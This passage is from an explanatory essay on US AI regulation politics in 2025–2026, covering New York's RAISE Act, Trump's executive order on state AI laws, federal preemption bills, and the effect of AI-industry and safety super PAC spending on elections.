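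The timing is also weak evidence that Leading the Future influenced Hochul's rewrite. Its first advertisement against Bores came out the same week as the rewrite, too late to have prompted it, although the network had announced its campaign against him in November. That advertisement attacked the RAISE Act, warning that it would "crush innovation", before the network turned to immigration. The San Francisco Public Press says Leading the Future donated to Hochul's campaign, but the fundraising it describes in detail involved Conway and Tech:NYC, not the super PAC.

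Hochul also had a legitimate policy reason to copy California. Matching laws in two large states weakened the complaint that companies would face fifty different sets of rules, just as President Trump was preparing an order against state AI laws. A critic of her plan warned in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* that a law meant as a minimum standard would become the maximum, which could also be true. Lobbying and fundraising probably affected the RAISE Act more than super PAC spending did, though a governor facing re-election would have known that the same investors had $100 million for elections.

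### Preemption by executive order

In early December 2025, Republican leaders dropped preemption of state AI laws from the annual defense bill. This was their second failed attempt at preemption, after the Senate rejected it 99–1 that July. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were holding firm, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

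Trump signed his executive order on 11 December. An order cannot cancel a state law, so this one set up the Justice Department's task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered excessive. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has fought every federal attempt since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

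The task force could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, which courts treat as a violation of the Constitution. The RAISE Act may be easier to defend against this argument than SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's law covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's has no such limit.

A lasting override would have to come from Congress, where members and the White House produced one proposal after another in 2026:

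| Date | Proposal | Named backers | State laws | Main federal rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | National Policy Framework | White House | Override those that impose "undue burdens" | A minimally burdensome national standard |
| By June | TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft) | Sen. Marsha Blackburn (R) | Override in favor of a national framework | Federal evaluation of advanced models |
| 4 June | Great American AI Act (draft) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Three-year bar on laws "specifically regulating the development" of models | Audits of the leading developers |
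| 23 July | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Obernolte, Trahan and Rep. Scott Franklin (R) | Narrower override than in June | Independent audits, incident reports, risk assessments |
| September | Senate draft | Senate negotiators | Override | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models |

Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the White House framework would have left states some authority. Blackburn still had not formally introduced her bill in June, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*.

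The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan was the first with a sponsor from each party. It ran to 269 pages, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers.

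Seven weeks later the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which had five original cosponsors and would impose heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, had objected to the June draft. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower preemption.

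Senate negotiators went further in September. They wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block the release of unsafe models, along with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The 99–1 vote of 2025 was still the best record of senators' positions, and it was on a moratorium with no federal safety rules attached.

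### Who gained from the new bills?

Leading the Future could point out that all five proposals would override at least some state laws. Preemption lost by 98 votes in 2025, and a year later every major federal bill started from it. But the network's money was hardly necessary to keep Congress considering the idea, because the president and Ted Cruz wanted preemption anyway and Obernolte had favored a national standard before the network existed.

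The safety rules attached to preemption proposals grew much stronger over the same period. The House moratorium of 2025 offered states nothing in return for giving up their laws, while the Senate draft of September 2026 would have let the government block a model. Anthropic had called for a similar power in July. The Senate draft was close to Public First's position that Congress should override states only if it passed stronger safeguards, and far from the White House's call for minimal burdens.

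Public First's spending is only one possible reason for that shift. Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks easier to see, and safety tests were popular with voters. Public First's opponents also needed Democratic votes to pass the bills in the Senate, which gave supporters of safeguards bargaining power without spending anything. That need for votes explains the shift just as well as the network's spending does.

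A fairer test of either network's influence would compare members it helped with similar members it did not. If the members it helped became more likely than the others to cosponsor the network's preferred bill, and had not already favored it, that would suggest the spending had some effect.

### Running against the money

Some candidates found it more useful to campaign against AI money than to accept it. Doug Fiefia attacked AI super PACs on his way to the Utah state Senate and plans to keep working on AI policy there. "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't," Fiefia told Axios. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews mocked her opponent's ties to data centers and also won.

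In the same Utah primary, however, state legislator Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore and tried to make his position on Stratos, a huge proposed data center project, central to the race, but she lost. Moore did not oppose the project outright. He stressed the importance of data centers to national security and said local communities should have a say over water.

Refusing the money is harder than campaigning against it, because a candidate receives no money to return when Leading the Future buys an advertisement. A candidate can pledge to refuse direct gifts from AI executives and company committees and to condemn outside advertisements, but cannot stop those advertisements from running. The clearest evidence of a backlash therefore comes from what candidates said about the groups, and most of those candidates had other advantages.

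Bores thinks the attacks raised the profile of AI as an issue. He has an obvious reason to find some good in a race he lost, but he is probably right, since few state bills receive months of national coverage. It is less certain that other legislators found his example encouraging. He became much better known, but a cautious legislator could take his loss as a reason to stay away from AI, even if Leading the Future's advertisements had no effect.

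### What the networks have left

In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, describing a strategy that OpenAI's own president had helped fund. His remark is weak evidence about the money's effects, because OpenAI had been distancing itself from Leading the Future for months and Altman had good reason to sound unimpressed. It is better evidence that the spending had come to embarrass people in the industry. At the end of that month, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) reported that the network appeared to be "flickering out".

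That was premature. Stan reported that Leading the Future had $20 million left, enough to pay for more than 50 efforts the size of its advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas. The group's non-profit, Build American AI, has separate funds and does not have to publish its current balance.

After the June primaries, Vlasto said the network plans to keep backing candidates who support a national framework with guardrails. Bot Mutiny noted that the network did not answer The Intercept's questions about its retreat from close races.

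Public First's Democratic super PAC had nearly run out of money by the end of September, though the network's non-profit could give it more at any time. Public First's promise to stand by every official who backs AI safeguards will be expensive to keep if Leading the Future returns to House primaries in 2028.

White argues that crypto's losses have significantly weakened the fear that gives it influence in Congress. The same should be true of the AI groups, which had less money and a shorter record. But a group with money left can still threaten a $5 million attack, and incumbents can dislike that prospect even if they expect to win.

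### The new officeholders

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Their nominee in Manhattan, Micah Lasher, held much the same views on AI as Bores.

PBS News reported that the new Democratic governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia promised a hard line on data centers, but new restrictions generally need the legislature's approval. The promises are also more about data centers than the AI models that run in them, so a governor could keep them all without signing an AI safety law.

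Preemption will be harder to pass on the industry's terms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Smith also links the election to a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares over the following days. Share prices fall for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think the industry's political spending had made it safe.

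On their own, Democrats can hold hearings and refuse to override state AI laws. To enact federal safety rules, they need either the signature of a president who wants light regulation or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. Until the two sides agree on a bill, the laws in California and New York will be the closest thing the country has to national rules for the most powerful models.
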